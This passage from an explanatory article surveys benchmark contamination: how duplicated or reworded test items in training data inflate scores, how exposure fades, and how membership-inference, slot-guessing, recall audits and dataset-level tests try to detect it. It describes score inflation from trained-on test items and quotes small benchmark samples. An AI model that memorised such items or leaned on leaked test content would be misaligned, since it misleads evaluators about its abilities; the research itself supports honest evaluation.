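| MBPP (HumanEval) | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

The MuSR items are murder mysteries with two suspects, generated from a tree of clues. For the semantic duplicates in the table, the researchers generated a new story from the same tree. MuSR scores rose by about 20 points, equally for seen and unseen items. Scores on TrueDetective, a harder set of detective puzzles, stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that the model improves on the whole benchmark, including items it was not trained on in any form, but not on related tasks.

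The equal gains suggest that the model had learnt how to solve mysteries of this type, with help from the reasoning Claude had written, rather than recalling particular mysteries. When a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the reasoning, the score reached about 82% rather than 86 or 87%. The improvement is real if a builder only wants to know how well a model solves MuSR-style mysteries, but the score is misleading if the builder offers MuSR as a test of reasoning in general, because the model gained 20 points without any sign of reasoning better elsewhere. Deleting every copy of an item doesn't solve this problem, because copies of the other items are enough to raise the score.

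The other two benchmarks, ZebraLogic and MBPP, fit the pattern less well. Paraphrases of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and when the researchers also shuffled the clues and swapped the categories (shapes for colours, say), scores fell by more than 8 points. These results are hard to interpret because about half of the puzzles were already in Olmo 3's training data. Semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised scores on HumanEval, the control, by 11.7 points, more than they raised scores on MBPP itself. This looks like ordinary learning, since the new solutions had explanatory comments on every line and may simply have made the model better at programming.

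The controls are also weak, as the researchers acknowledge. Olmo 3 scores 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%. Olmo 3 could have become noticeably better at reasoning and still have found those puzzles too hard. ARC-Challenge's science questions have little to do with logic puzzles.

Training on any similar text might also have raised the scores. To test this, the researchers trained the model on the texts in Olmo 3's post-training data that were most similar to the items but weren't duplicates. MuSR and MBPP scores changed by less than 3 points, and the ZebraLogic score fell, so similarity of topic alone is an unlikely cause. But the test does not separate the effect of duplicates from that of new puzzles of the same type, because the data contained no MuSR-like mysteries. Finding out whether duplication matters at all for the unseen half would require training the model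 on new mysteries, generated in the same way but unrelated to any test item.

### Duplicates at a realistic rate

In those experiments, the model trained on little besides duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic mixture. About 40% of the MBPP candidates in the top 0.1% were duplicates, which works out to about 4 in 10,000. So they took 10,000 examples from Olmo 3's post-training data and replaced 500 of them with semantic duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 items. They trained three models on this mixture, and on a clean version for comparison.

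After ten passes through the data, the models trained on duplicates led by 13 to 17 points on the seen items. On the unseen items, Olmo 3 led by 11.4 points, and two open-weight models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, led by 9.9 and 11.4.

Ten passes is a lot, since the Olmo team makes only two in this kind of training to avoid overfitting (learning the examples too closely). After five passes, Olmo 3 had no lead on the unseen items, though Qwen3-8B led by 5.2 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 12.6. About half of Olmo 3's eventual lead arose because the comparison model got worse. The experiment also took its duplicate rate from beginners' programming exercises, which are everywhere on the internet, whereas the search found no duplicates of MuSR. The experiment shows that a small proportion of duplicates can matter, but the 10 or 11 points are not an estimate of how much any published score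 is inflated.

### How the number of copies matters

Exact copies are easier to study because researchers can decide how many to add, but they must make sure the corpus doesn't already contain others. For *Hubble* (2025), a set of models for studying memorisation, the developers searched the whole corpus and removed existing copies of the longer texts they planned to insert. Doing the same for short test items would have meant deleting too many documents, so they inserted only items that weren't already there.

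Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied MATH, a benchmark of competition problems that require written solutions. They trained small models (34 million to 344 million parameters) from scratch and added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem test set to the training text. With up to 10 copies, the models scored about as poorly as those that had seen none. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

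The models had learnt only the wording. When the researchers rephrased the problems or changed the numbers, no model scored above 0.04%, however many copies it had trained on. Olmo 3 did much better with reworded mysteries, but it could already solve two-thirds of them before the extra training, whereas Schaeffer's models had almost no mathematical ability to build on.

Exposure left traces well before it affected the score. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the reference solutions. They fitted it with a standard formula:

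L = E + C₀ × C^(−α)

Here C is the amount of computation spent on training, and C₀ and α are constants that determine how fast the loss falls. E is the loss that would remain after unlimited training on the same kind of text. With no copies of the test set in the training data, E was 3.594. Adding a single copy brought the loss of almost all the models below that value. If the formula holds at larger scales, no amount of training on the clean text could have done the same. Yet a single copy had no visible effect on the number of problems solved, so a builder who finds one copy of an item in the training data can't assume that it affected the score.

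The threshold of 100 copies does not carry over to commercial models. Each copy of the test set has about 1.4 million tokens, and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies were equal to 2% of its training text, and about 20% of the smallest model's. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 100 copies would make up 0.0014%. But commercial models are far larger, and larger models memorise more from each copy. The experiment doesn't show whether their size would outweigh the copies' smaller share of the training text.

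It seems to take fewer copies to raise a score on a multiple-choice test. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* added questions from seven such benchmarks to the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. The largest model scored 52% on questions that were not in its training data, 68% on those that appeared four times and 95% on those that appeared 144 times. A model only has to give the right option a slightly higher probability than the others to answer a multiple-choice question, but it has to get every token right to reproduce a written solution.

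The difference matters more as solutions get longer. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of continuing correctly at each token. It will reproduce a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. In practice, a model that has memorised a solution becomes more certain as it goes along. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at token t is roughly E + A × t^(−α), with new values of E and α for each model. The chance of reproducing all T tokens is then approximately:

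P(T) = exp(−E(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α))

If E is clearly above zero, the chance that the model recites a solution shrinks exponentially with the solution's length. If E is close to zero and α is at most 1, the chance shrinks more slowly but still approaches zero. If E is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the model's uncertainty falls so quickly that the chance levels off above zero, and the model can recite solutions of any length.

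This also explains why a score depends on temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At 0, the model always picks the likeliest token, so it can keep reproducing a memorised solution. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, models trained on few copies solved about half as many problems, while those trained on many copies solved as little as a fortieth as many. They call high temperature a "truth serum" because it exposes memorisation, though it might work less well on a large model, which could lose the memorised wording and still work out the answer.

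### Whether later training erases exposure

Models can forget items they saw early in training. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, a model with 124 million parameters saw some questions up to 144 times early in training. The Chinchilla rule recommends training on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. After training on a further five times that amount of new text, the model did no better on those questions than on others. Many commercial models train on more than ten times the recommended amount, so they could also forget items they saw early.

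The effect also appeared in a larger model. The researchers took a partly trained OLMo-7B, an older relative of Olmo 3, and showed it benchmark questions four times, which raised its scores by 17 points on average. They then continued its normal training for 13% of the remaining time. This erased 87% of the gain, leaving about 2 points. The gain fades only if the later training text is new, and it faded least on questions that kept reappearing throughout training. A popular benchmark copied onto many websites may reappear in this way.

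Schaeffer and colleagues found similar forgetting for written solutions. More training on new text made clean models better at predicting the MATH solutions, but made models that had seen many copies of the test set worse. Similarly, fine-tuning on MATH's training problems helped models that had seen fewer than 10 copies and hurt those that had seen more. Most of the models it hurt improved on altered problems, so they were learning some mathematics, but they were losing the memorised solutions faster. If a test score falls after such training, the reason may be that the model is forgetting solutions it had memorised.

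The evidence is mixed on whether late exposure matters most. The Olmo team concentrated on midtraining because, in its reading of earlier research, models memorise most strongly near the end of training. But *Data Contamination* (2022), one of the two studies it cites, compared test items inserted in the first, middle and last third of pre-training and found that memorisation was strongest for the middle third. The study also measured exploitation, meaning how far the model used what it had memorised to score higher on the test. Items from the first third raised scores by up to 17%, while items from the last third did not raise them. The study used a much smaller model than the Olmo team did and fine-tuned it on the task before testing, which may explain the difference.

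The Olmo team's view is safer for post-training data, because little or no training follows in which the model could forget it. The ZebraLogic puzzles were in the data for Olmo 3's last stage of training. A developer who found the same puzzles early in the pre-training data would have much less reason to worry. But to tell the two cases apart, the developer would need to know the order of the training data.

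## Inferring from a model's behaviour whether it saw one item

A developer can look up what its model was trained on and when, but everyone else has to infer this from the finished model's behaviour. A benchmark builder can measure the probability the model assigns to an item's wording, or ask the model for part of the item and check whether it produces something it could not have guessed.

### How a membership test works

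Training raises the probability that a model gives to its training text, so a model should find an item it has trained on less surprising than a similar item it hasn't. A membership test looks for this difference in three steps:

1. Feed the text to the model and record the probability it gives to each token, based on the tokens before it.
2. Combine these probabilities into a single score.
3. Call the text exposed if the score passes a chosen threshold.

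The simplest score is the loss. For a text x with N tokens, it is

L(x) = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability of token i given the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all N tokens. A low loss counts as a sign of exposure. But the loss is also low for any text that is easy to predict. As Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, point out, simple sentences that never appeared in the training data can therefore pass for exposed ones.

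Min-K% Prob, a test from 2023, leaves out the easy tokens. It keeps only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, say 20%, and averages their logarithms:

Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens in E

where E is the set of least likely tokens. In the baker problem, a reader can guess many of the words in advance, but not that the baker bakes "twelve" trays or that each holds "forty" rolls. Suppose these two tokens make up E. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.001 and 0.004 gets a score of −6.2, and a model that gives them 0.02 and 0.05 gets −3.5. With the threshold at −5, only the second result counts as exposure.

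Other tests correct for the difficulty of the text by comparing the model's loss with a second measure. One divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. A reference-model test subtracts the loss of a second model that has not seen the text. If the first model's loss is much lower than the second's, the first model may have seen the text in training.

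Researchers try these tests on texts they know the model did or did not see in training, and usually report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen exposed text gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unexposed one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC is an average, it can hide a test's inability to identify any particular text with confidence. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) therefore argued for a stricter measure, which sets the threshold so that the test wrongly flags very few unexposed texts, such as 0.1%, and counts how many exposed texts it still catches.

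### What closed interfaces leave out

All of these scores require the probability of every token in a text that the tester chooses. Open-weight models provide this, but interfaces to closed models mostly return only the model's answer as text. Some have also returned probabilities for the most likely tokens in that answer, but these are not enough to score a benchmark item.

Companies have a commercial reason to withhold this information, because a competitor could use it to train a copy of the model, much as NVIDIA did with a larger model of its own. Maini and colleagues suggest that in a copyright dispute, a trusted third party such as a law enforcement agency could get access to a model's loss, which ordinary users lack, but a benchmark builder can't count on such access.

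Benchmark builders therefore can't run these tests on most leading models, but it is still useful to know how well the tests work on models where they can be run.

### What the early successes had detected

The first results looked promising. Min-K% Prob reached an AUC of 0.74 with one Meta model on WikiMIA, a widely used collection for trying out membership tests. WikiMIA treats Wikipedia texts about events from before 2017 as exposed and texts from after the start of 2023 as unexposed.

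Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, then trained a simple classifier to sort the same texts by counting words, without using any language model. It reached an AUC of 0.99, and the most useful words were years, such as "2014" and "2023". A membership test can succeed on such a collection by detecting that some texts are about recent events, so its success there is not evidence that it can detect training.

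Maini and colleagues removed the difference in dates by using the Pythia models, whose open training corpus, the Pile, came with a randomly selected portion that was held out of training. When the seen and unseen Wikipedia texts both came from the Pile, the AUC of Min-K% Prob fell from nearly 0.7 to about 0.5. The researchers also compared the held-out Pile texts with Wikipedia articles from after 2023. Pythia had trained on neither group, yet the test identified the older texts as exposed with an AUC of 0.7. A builder who compares an old benchmark with newly written items could likewise mistake a difference in dates for exposure.

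*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion from five tests on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. For the largest model, the AUC over the whole Pile was 0.513 for the loss, 0.521 for Min-K% Prob and 0.558 for the best test, which used a reference model. Only code from GitHub gave AUCs clearly above 0.6. Meeus and colleagues later found that their word counter could partly separate those texts too.

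Duan and colleagues offer two explanations for these results. The models had trained on most texts about once, in a very large corpus, so each text had little effect on them. Many unexposed texts also overlapped with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the 7-word runs in the unexposed Wikipedia texts also occurred in the Pile. When the researchers changed a few tokens in texts the models had trained on, the tests classed the altered texts as unexposed, often more firmly than texts the models had never seen. This suggests that a test on an item's original wording could miss a forum user's retelling of it in the training data.

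### An exception for mathematics problems

The newest comparison, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), covers all stages of training in OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The researchers matched exposed and unexposed texts on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality, so that a classifier based on word counts could no longer tell the groups apart. They then ran 18 membership tests. The best, including the zlib test, one of the oldest and simplest, averaged an AUC of 0.68.

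On GSM8K, however, several tests distinguished seen from unseen problems almost perfectly. Shi and colleagues compared problems that OLMo 2 had trained on with others from the same set that it had not. The zlib test had an AUC of 0.99 for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, and 1.00 for the Olmo 3 model of the same size. The problems used in training appeared six times each in the training data, but repetition alone doesn't explain the result, since ordinary web pages that appeared nine times were much harder to detect. Other mathematics problems written for training were also unusually easy to detect, but web pages and forum posts about mathematics were not.

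This exception is important because GSM8K is the kind of text that benchmark builders care about. The third premise of the argument against certifying items, that behaviour does not reliably reveal exposure, is therefore false for some items in some models. But Shi and colleagues could establish this only because they knew which problems OLMo 2 had trained on. A builder who gets a suspicious score from a model with undisclosed training data doesn't know whether the test works for that model and item, as it did for OLMo 2 and GSM8K, or does little better than chance, as in many other cases.

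### Comparing the model with one that never saw the text

The tests might do poorly because they are crude, or because a single exposure leaves too little trace. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), a much more expensive test that Carlini and colleagues had introduced. It works roughly as follows:

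1. Train many reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of texts. About half of them will have seen any given text.
2. Record the loss of every reference model on the text. This gives one range of values for models that saw it and another for models that didn't.
3. Measure the loss of the model under test and calculate which range it fits better.

Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for each attack. When the models were trained on a standard amount of text for one pass, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, depending on model size. This is clearly better than chance (0.5), but many individual verdicts could change with the random order of the training data. Repeated passes made the attack stronger, and for one model the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

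To repeat this on a commercial model, an outsider would need its design, its training recipe and a large sample of similar data, and would have to pay for about 128 training runs of the same size. Even the company that built the model would be unlikely to do that.

A newer experiment needed only one extra training run because it started from a model with open data. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the 50-billion-token midtraining of OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter version. They first matched documents in 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, then added one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip, to the training data. The official model had trained on the same data in the same order but without the added documents, so it served as the comparison.

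The main results cover 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, of which the model saw one document once:

| What the tester compares the model with | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (loss) | 0.519 |
| Nothing (Min-K% Prob) | 0.527 |
| The public version from before midtraining | 0.603 |
| A run on the official data in a different order | 0.745 |
| The exact twin | 0.767 |

Exposure left a trace, as the inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85.4% of the pairs. But the gain varied so much between documents that it could seldom be used to tell whether a particular one had been seen. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unexposed documents, the comparison with the exact twin, which no outsider has for a commercial model, caught only 3.8% of the exposed ones.

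Short texts did better. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each kind of document, they caught 52% of the posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Many benchmark items are closer in length to a forum post than to a paper. Extra copies helped too: the share of papers caught rose from 6% with one copy to 41% with four and 79% with eight. (These last figures are rough, because they rest on about 100 pairs each.)

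The experiment also revealed a source of false alarms. Most of the inserted text consisted of scientific papers, and training on it raised the probability the model assigned to other scientific papers, including ones it had never seen. This increase was almost twice as large as the additional increase from training on a particular paper. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of grade-school mathematics problems may assign a high probability to one it has never seen.

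### Why nobody can establish the false-positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that better tests would not solve the problem. They have in mind a writer who wants to convince a judge that a company trained a model on a certain text. The writer must show that the test would be unlikely to flag the text if the company had not used it. The relevant false-positive rate is therefore

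FPR = Pr(the score of x passes the threshold | the model trained without x)

Here the text x is fixed, and the probability is over possible training runs. To estimate it, one would have to retrain the model several times without x. Outsiders cannot do this because they don't know the rest of the training data or the training procedure, and they could not afford the runs anyway.

Researchers usually estimate a test's false-positive rate for an item x by running the test on other texts that the model cannot have seen and counting how many it flags. Zhang and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which this estimate is badly wrong. Suppose that half of all possible training runs without x would produce a model with a low loss on x, while every other unseen text always gets a high loss. A test that flags low loss would flag none of the other texts, so its false-positive rate would seem to be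 zero, but for x it would be 50%.

The substitutes also have to resemble x. Texts from after the model's training cutoff differ in date and topic, as WikiMIA showed. Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff can reduce the difference, but then the test covers only a narrow period, and the company may have collected that source long before the official date. Unpublished drafts raise a subtler problem, because other texts may discuss the published version. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked the name "Harry Potter" at random and could equally have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model that never trained on the books would still give the published name a higher probability, because the web is full of articles and fan pages about Harry Potter.

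Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, present a method that can be added to existing tests and is meant to guarantee a limit on the expected share of false positives among the flagged texts. But the guarantee is of little use if the underlying test is weak. Banaei and colleagues applied a standard procedure of this kind to their own data, with the limit at 5%. The simple comparison with the exact twin identified no exposed documents. A refined score identified about 54 of the 4,832 when half of the candidates were exposed, and essentially none when 5% or fewer were. They also note that the procedure needs suitable unexposed texts for calibration, which raises the same difficulty that Zhang and colleagues describe.

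A benchmark builder has less to prove than someone bringing a lawsuit. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that membership tests often flag examples the model never saw but that closely resemble its training data. These false positives would ruin a claim that a company used one exact document, but they may be acceptable to a builder, since a reworded copy of an item can also give away the answer. However, a model that has only learnt the subject can also give a suspicious score, and the builder can't tell whether it has done that or seen a copy of the item.

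Zhang and colleagues also accept membership tests as a first filter when a more careful check follows. The filter's usefulness depends on how many items are exposed. In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 items, 10% of them exposed, a test that catches 2% of the exposed items and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 2 exposed items and 9 unexposed ones.

| | Exposed | Not exposed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
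| Flagged | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Not flagged | 98 | 891 | 989 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 2 of the 11 flagged items, or about 18%, were exposed. A builder who deleted all 11 would lose nine unexposed items and keep 98 exposed ones. Passing the test barely lowers the chance that an item was exposed, from 10% to 9.9%. The rates Banaei and colleagues measured lead to a similar result. If 5% of documents are exposed, only 17% of those flagged in the comparison with the exact twin are exposed.

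### Hiding part of an item

A builder without access to probabilities can still use Testset Slot Guessing (TS-Guessing), which hides part of a test item and asks the model to fill it in. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* tests six models with two versions of this method on 513 MMLU questions.

In the first version, the tester replaces one wrong option of a multiple-choice question with a blank, tells the model which option is correct, and asks for the missing option's original text. Knowing the subject shouldn't be enough to supply it, since many wrong options are possible. The tester flags the question if the model's answer shares at least half of its words with the original. In the second version, the tester blanks out the longest content word in the question and flags the question if the model supplies exactly that word.

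The method attracted attention because OpenAI's models did well at it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, in tests by the researchers who introduced the method, these models reproduced the exact text of the missing MMLU option more than half of the time.

The easier a blank is to fill, the less a correct guess suggests that the model saw the item. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Sydney, Perth and a blank. Anyone who knows the country might write "Melbourne". In the baker problem, the longest word is "consecutive", and "five ___ mornings" leaves few other choices. The study of 513 questions uses the size of the vocabulary to estimate the chance of guessing the missing word at about 0.002%. That would be right for random guessing, but a language model is built to predict missing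 words from their context.

Items that a model cannot have seen give a fairer baseline. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) compares newly generated questions on machine learning and finance with existing benchmarks by testing Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three models guessed the missing options much less often on the new questions. The paper suggests that patterns among the options made some of them guessable even there. The comparison supports the view that the older benchmarks had leaked, although their options may also be easier to guess. The comparison can't show which correct guesses came from memory.

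Other tests that need only text have done badly. Shi and colleagues tried two. One asks the model to complete an item from its first part, and the other asks it to pick out the original wording from several versions. Both had an average AUC of 0.49.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Longer answers are harder to guess by luck. The best-known example is OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, each made from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the unrepaired code, and has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. The reference answer is the fix that the project's programmers made.

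OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, a Django task, the hidden tests required a setting called edit_only that the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the task's number, description, reference fix and tests. It had 15 turns per task to draw out details, and could change its approach after each reply. A second model judged how much specific information each reply added to the prompt, and graded the evidence from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

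All three models reproduced reference fixes or details of the task text for some tasks. In one example, Gemini received only a task number and returned the gist of the description, the corrected line of code and its position in the file. Claude named the file and function that a fix had changed, and quoted a two-line comment from it word for word. GPT-5.2 received part of a description and produced the two lines that the fix had added. OpenAI concluded that all three had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

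The examples are not equally strong. GPT-5.2's two lines make a function stop early if the username or password is missing. The prompt mentioned a missing username, so a good programmer might have written something very similar. The comment that Claude quoted is much harder to guess, but it doesn't show that Claude had seen the benchmark. The fix deleted that comment and the code below it, so both were already in the project's public code, and Claude could have learnt them from any older copy. As with Cursor's code base, the model may have an advantage whether it saw the benchmark or only the project, but keeping the benchmark's own files out of the training data would not have stopped Claude from learning the comment from an older copy.

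OpenAI published examples but did not state how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. The audit therefore shows that models had seen particular tasks, but not how much this raised any model's score.

### Why recall is strong evidence and silence is weak

Zhang and colleagues exempt this kind of evidence from their objection, along with deliberate marks that a data owner places in a text before publishing it. If a model produces a long, unpredictable passage, there is no need to retrain it to see how unusual that is. They give a rough limit on the chance that a model would do so without having seen the text:

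FPR ≲ (number of prompts tried) / (number of plausible outputs)

This assumes that all plausible outputs are about equally likely. The comment that Claude quoted has 13 words. If each word could plausibly have been any of four, there would be 4¹³, or about 67 million, possible comments, and the chance of hitting the right one in 15 prompts would be less than one in 4 million. But if a bug has only 20 sensible fixes, 15 prompts could easily turn up the right one by luck. The prompts also must not contain the answer, which is why OpenAI had a judge check whether GPT-5 had leaked it.

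A model's failure to recall a text is much less informative, as an experiment by Hayes and colleagues shows. They took the 1,000 texts that their test rated most likely to have been in one model's training data, 713 of which actually were in it. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50 correctly. Even for the easiest of the 713, the model would have needed about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of doing so.

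How much training text a model reproduces also depends on the prompt. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared prompts on three open-data models, including the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and searched the full training data for the models' output. Some prompts were the first 50 tokens of a training document, and others were ordinary sentences absent from the training data. On a measure of near-verbatim copying, the document openings elicited 4 to 57 times as much training text as the ordinary sentences.

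Even when the models were given the opening of a real document to continue, only 0.14% to 0.52% of the outputs were passages of at least 50 tokens copied entirely from the training data. With no prompt, the models often reproduced as much training text as they did from document openings, but most of it was licences, code and templates that occur many times in the data. They are unlikely to reproduce a benchmark item this way if it appeared only once or twice. Developers can also train a closed model to decline requests for verbatim text, so the model may not reproduce an item even if it has memorised it.

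Researchers nevertheless sometimes conclude that a model has not seen a benchmark because tests found no evidence that it had. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) required uncontaminated pairs of models and benchmarks for its experiments, and used Min-K% Prob, TS-Guessing and a third test to select them from 14 models. The tests may have removed the worst cases, but they can't have ruled out exposure in the remaining pairs.

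A second hypothetical example shows that reciting a passage is much stronger evidence of exposure than failing to recite it is of non-exposure. Suppose again that 10% of items are exposed, and that a model recites a distinctive passage from 5% of exposed items but from only one in a million unexposed items. If it recites the passage, the probability that the item was exposed rises from 10% to 99.98%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 9.5%.

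## Testing a whole benchmark for exposure

Evidence too weak to show whether a model was exposed to one item can become clear over many items. Getting 52 heads in 100 tosses is no reason to suspect a coin, but a fair coin would give 5,200 or more heads in 10,000 tosses only about once in 30,000 attempts. Likewise, if exposure only slightly raises the probability a model assigns to the text of each item, the average over a whole benchmark may still reveal it.

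Most tests of this kind produce a p-value, which is the probability that a model never trained on the benchmark would give a result at least as extreme. A small p-value suggests that the model was trained on some of the benchmark, but doesn't identify which items. A builder can therefore use these tests to cast doubt on a score, but not to show that a particular item was absent from the training data.

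### Comparing the published order with shuffled ones

Builders publish their items in a file, in some order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that never trained on the file should find it no likelier than any other. A model that did train on it may have learnt which item follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this idea into a test:

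1. Join the items into one long text in their published order, and record the probability the model gives to the whole text.
2. Shuffle the items and repeat the measurement, many times over.
3. Count the shuffled versions that the model finds likelier than the published one.

If k of m shuffled versions are more likely than the original order, the p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1). For example, if none of 99 shuffled versions is more likely, the p-value is 1/100. It can't be lower than 1/(m + 1), so a p-value of one in a billion would take about a billion shuffles.

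A second version of the test avoids this cost. The tester cuts the file into, say, 50 groups of neighbouring items and shuffles only within each group. For each group i, the tester then computes

sᵢ = log p(published order) − average of log p(shuffled order)

and checks whether the average of all the sᵢ is above zero by more than chance would explain. The published order no longer has to beat nearly every shuffled one. It only has to do slightly better than average in group after group.

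The shuffled versions contain exactly the same items as the published file and differ only in order. This test therefore avoids Zhang and colleagues' objection to membership tests for single items, which is that no unseen text is similar enough to serve as a comparison. As long as the published order is arbitrary, the tester can set the false-positive rate without retraining the model.

That condition doesn't always hold. Some builders sort items by topic or difficulty, and many reading tests have several questions in a row about the same passage. Any competent model will assign a higher probability to such an order than to a random one, even if it wasn't trained on the file. Builders can prevent this by shuffling their items once before publishing them, as Oren and colleagues did with the test sets in their experiment.

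"Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models" describes a trial of its contamination test on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The model was trained on Wikipedia text and ten added test sets, mostly of about 1,000 items, which appeared between 1 and 100 times each. The test detected every set that appeared at least 10 times, and sometimes one that appeared only twice. It found little evidence of widespread contamination in four public models.

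However, the test only detects copies that keep the items in their original order. It will miss an item that somebody discussed on a forum, or the whole benchmark if the developer shuffled the items before training. Despite the "black box" in the paper's title, the test also requires token probabilities, which most interfaces to closed models don't provide.

### Comparing the benchmark with items the model cannot have seen

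Dataset inference doesn't depend on order. Maini and colleagues proposed it as an alternative to membership tests on single texts. Their example is an author who suspects that a company trained a model on a published book, and who still has unpublished drafts. The method has four steps:

1. Take a suspect set (the published text) and an unseen set of the same kind (the drafts), and split each into two halves, A and B.
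2. Run many membership tests on the A halves. The researchers used 52, many of them variants of one another.
3. Fit a simple linear model that combines the results to tell suspect texts from unseen ones. This step finds out which tests are informative for this kind of text.
4. Apply the fitted model to the B halves, and check whether the suspect texts look more like training data on average.

The researchers tried this on Pythia models with 20 parts of the Pile. With 1,000 texts from each part, the method distinguished training text from held-out text every time, at a p-value below 0.1. It produced no false positives when they compared two held-out sets. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough.

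A threshold of 0.1 is lenient. A builder who tests 20 models that never saw the benchmark should expect about two false alarms and has an 88% chance of at least one.

The unseen set is the harder requirement to meet, because it must come from the same distribution as the suspect set and must never have leaked. A builder can create one by setting aside a random part of a new benchmark before release, but it is usually too late to do this for an existing benchmark.

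Post-hoc dataset inference, as described in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026), is an attempt to generate the missing set of unseen text. The tester trains a small language model on half of the benchmark's text, then uses it to generate new endings for passages from the other half. The real endings are the suspect set and the generated ones are the unseen set. Because generated endings may be recognisable from the text alone, the tester trains two classifiers to tell them from the real ones. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the membership scores from the model under test. If adding the scores improves classification, this counts as evidence of exposure.

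### Checking whether examples still help

The third design, CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), needs no unseen set. It relies on language models' ability to pick up patterns from their prompt. Suppose the prompt contains one grade-school mathematics problem followed by the baker problem. The first problem shows the benchmark's format and vocabulary, which makes the second easier to predict for a model that has not trained on the benchmark. A model that has trained on it has already learned the format, and the first problem may even interfere with its recall of the second.

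In the version that Zarzecki and colleagues tested, the tester measures the average log-probability of each item twice, once alone and once after another item chosen at random from the same benchmark:

Δ(x) = log-probability of x after another item − log-probability of x alone

The contamination score is the share of items for which Δ is negative, meaning the example did harm. A score above 0.8 counts as strong contamination, a score below 0.6 as none, and anything in between as inconclusive. Like dataset inference, CoDeC needs token probabilities.

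### How the methods did outside the laboratory

Researchers had tried these methods mainly on models like Pythia, which went through a single stage of training on a large and well-documented corpus. Zarzecki and colleagues tested dataset inference, its post-hoc version and CoDeC on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters, most of which had also gone through post-training. In 335 evaluations where they knew the right answer, the methods gave it 201 times, or 60%. Adding up their results by method gives the following:

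| Method | Correct | Evaluations | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 105 | 144 | 73% |
| Post-hoc dataset inference | 25 | 47 | 53% |
| CoDeC | 71 | 144 | 49% |

Inconclusive CoDeC scores count as incorrect here. The shares aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers dropped the post-hoc method before the harder tests on specialised models.

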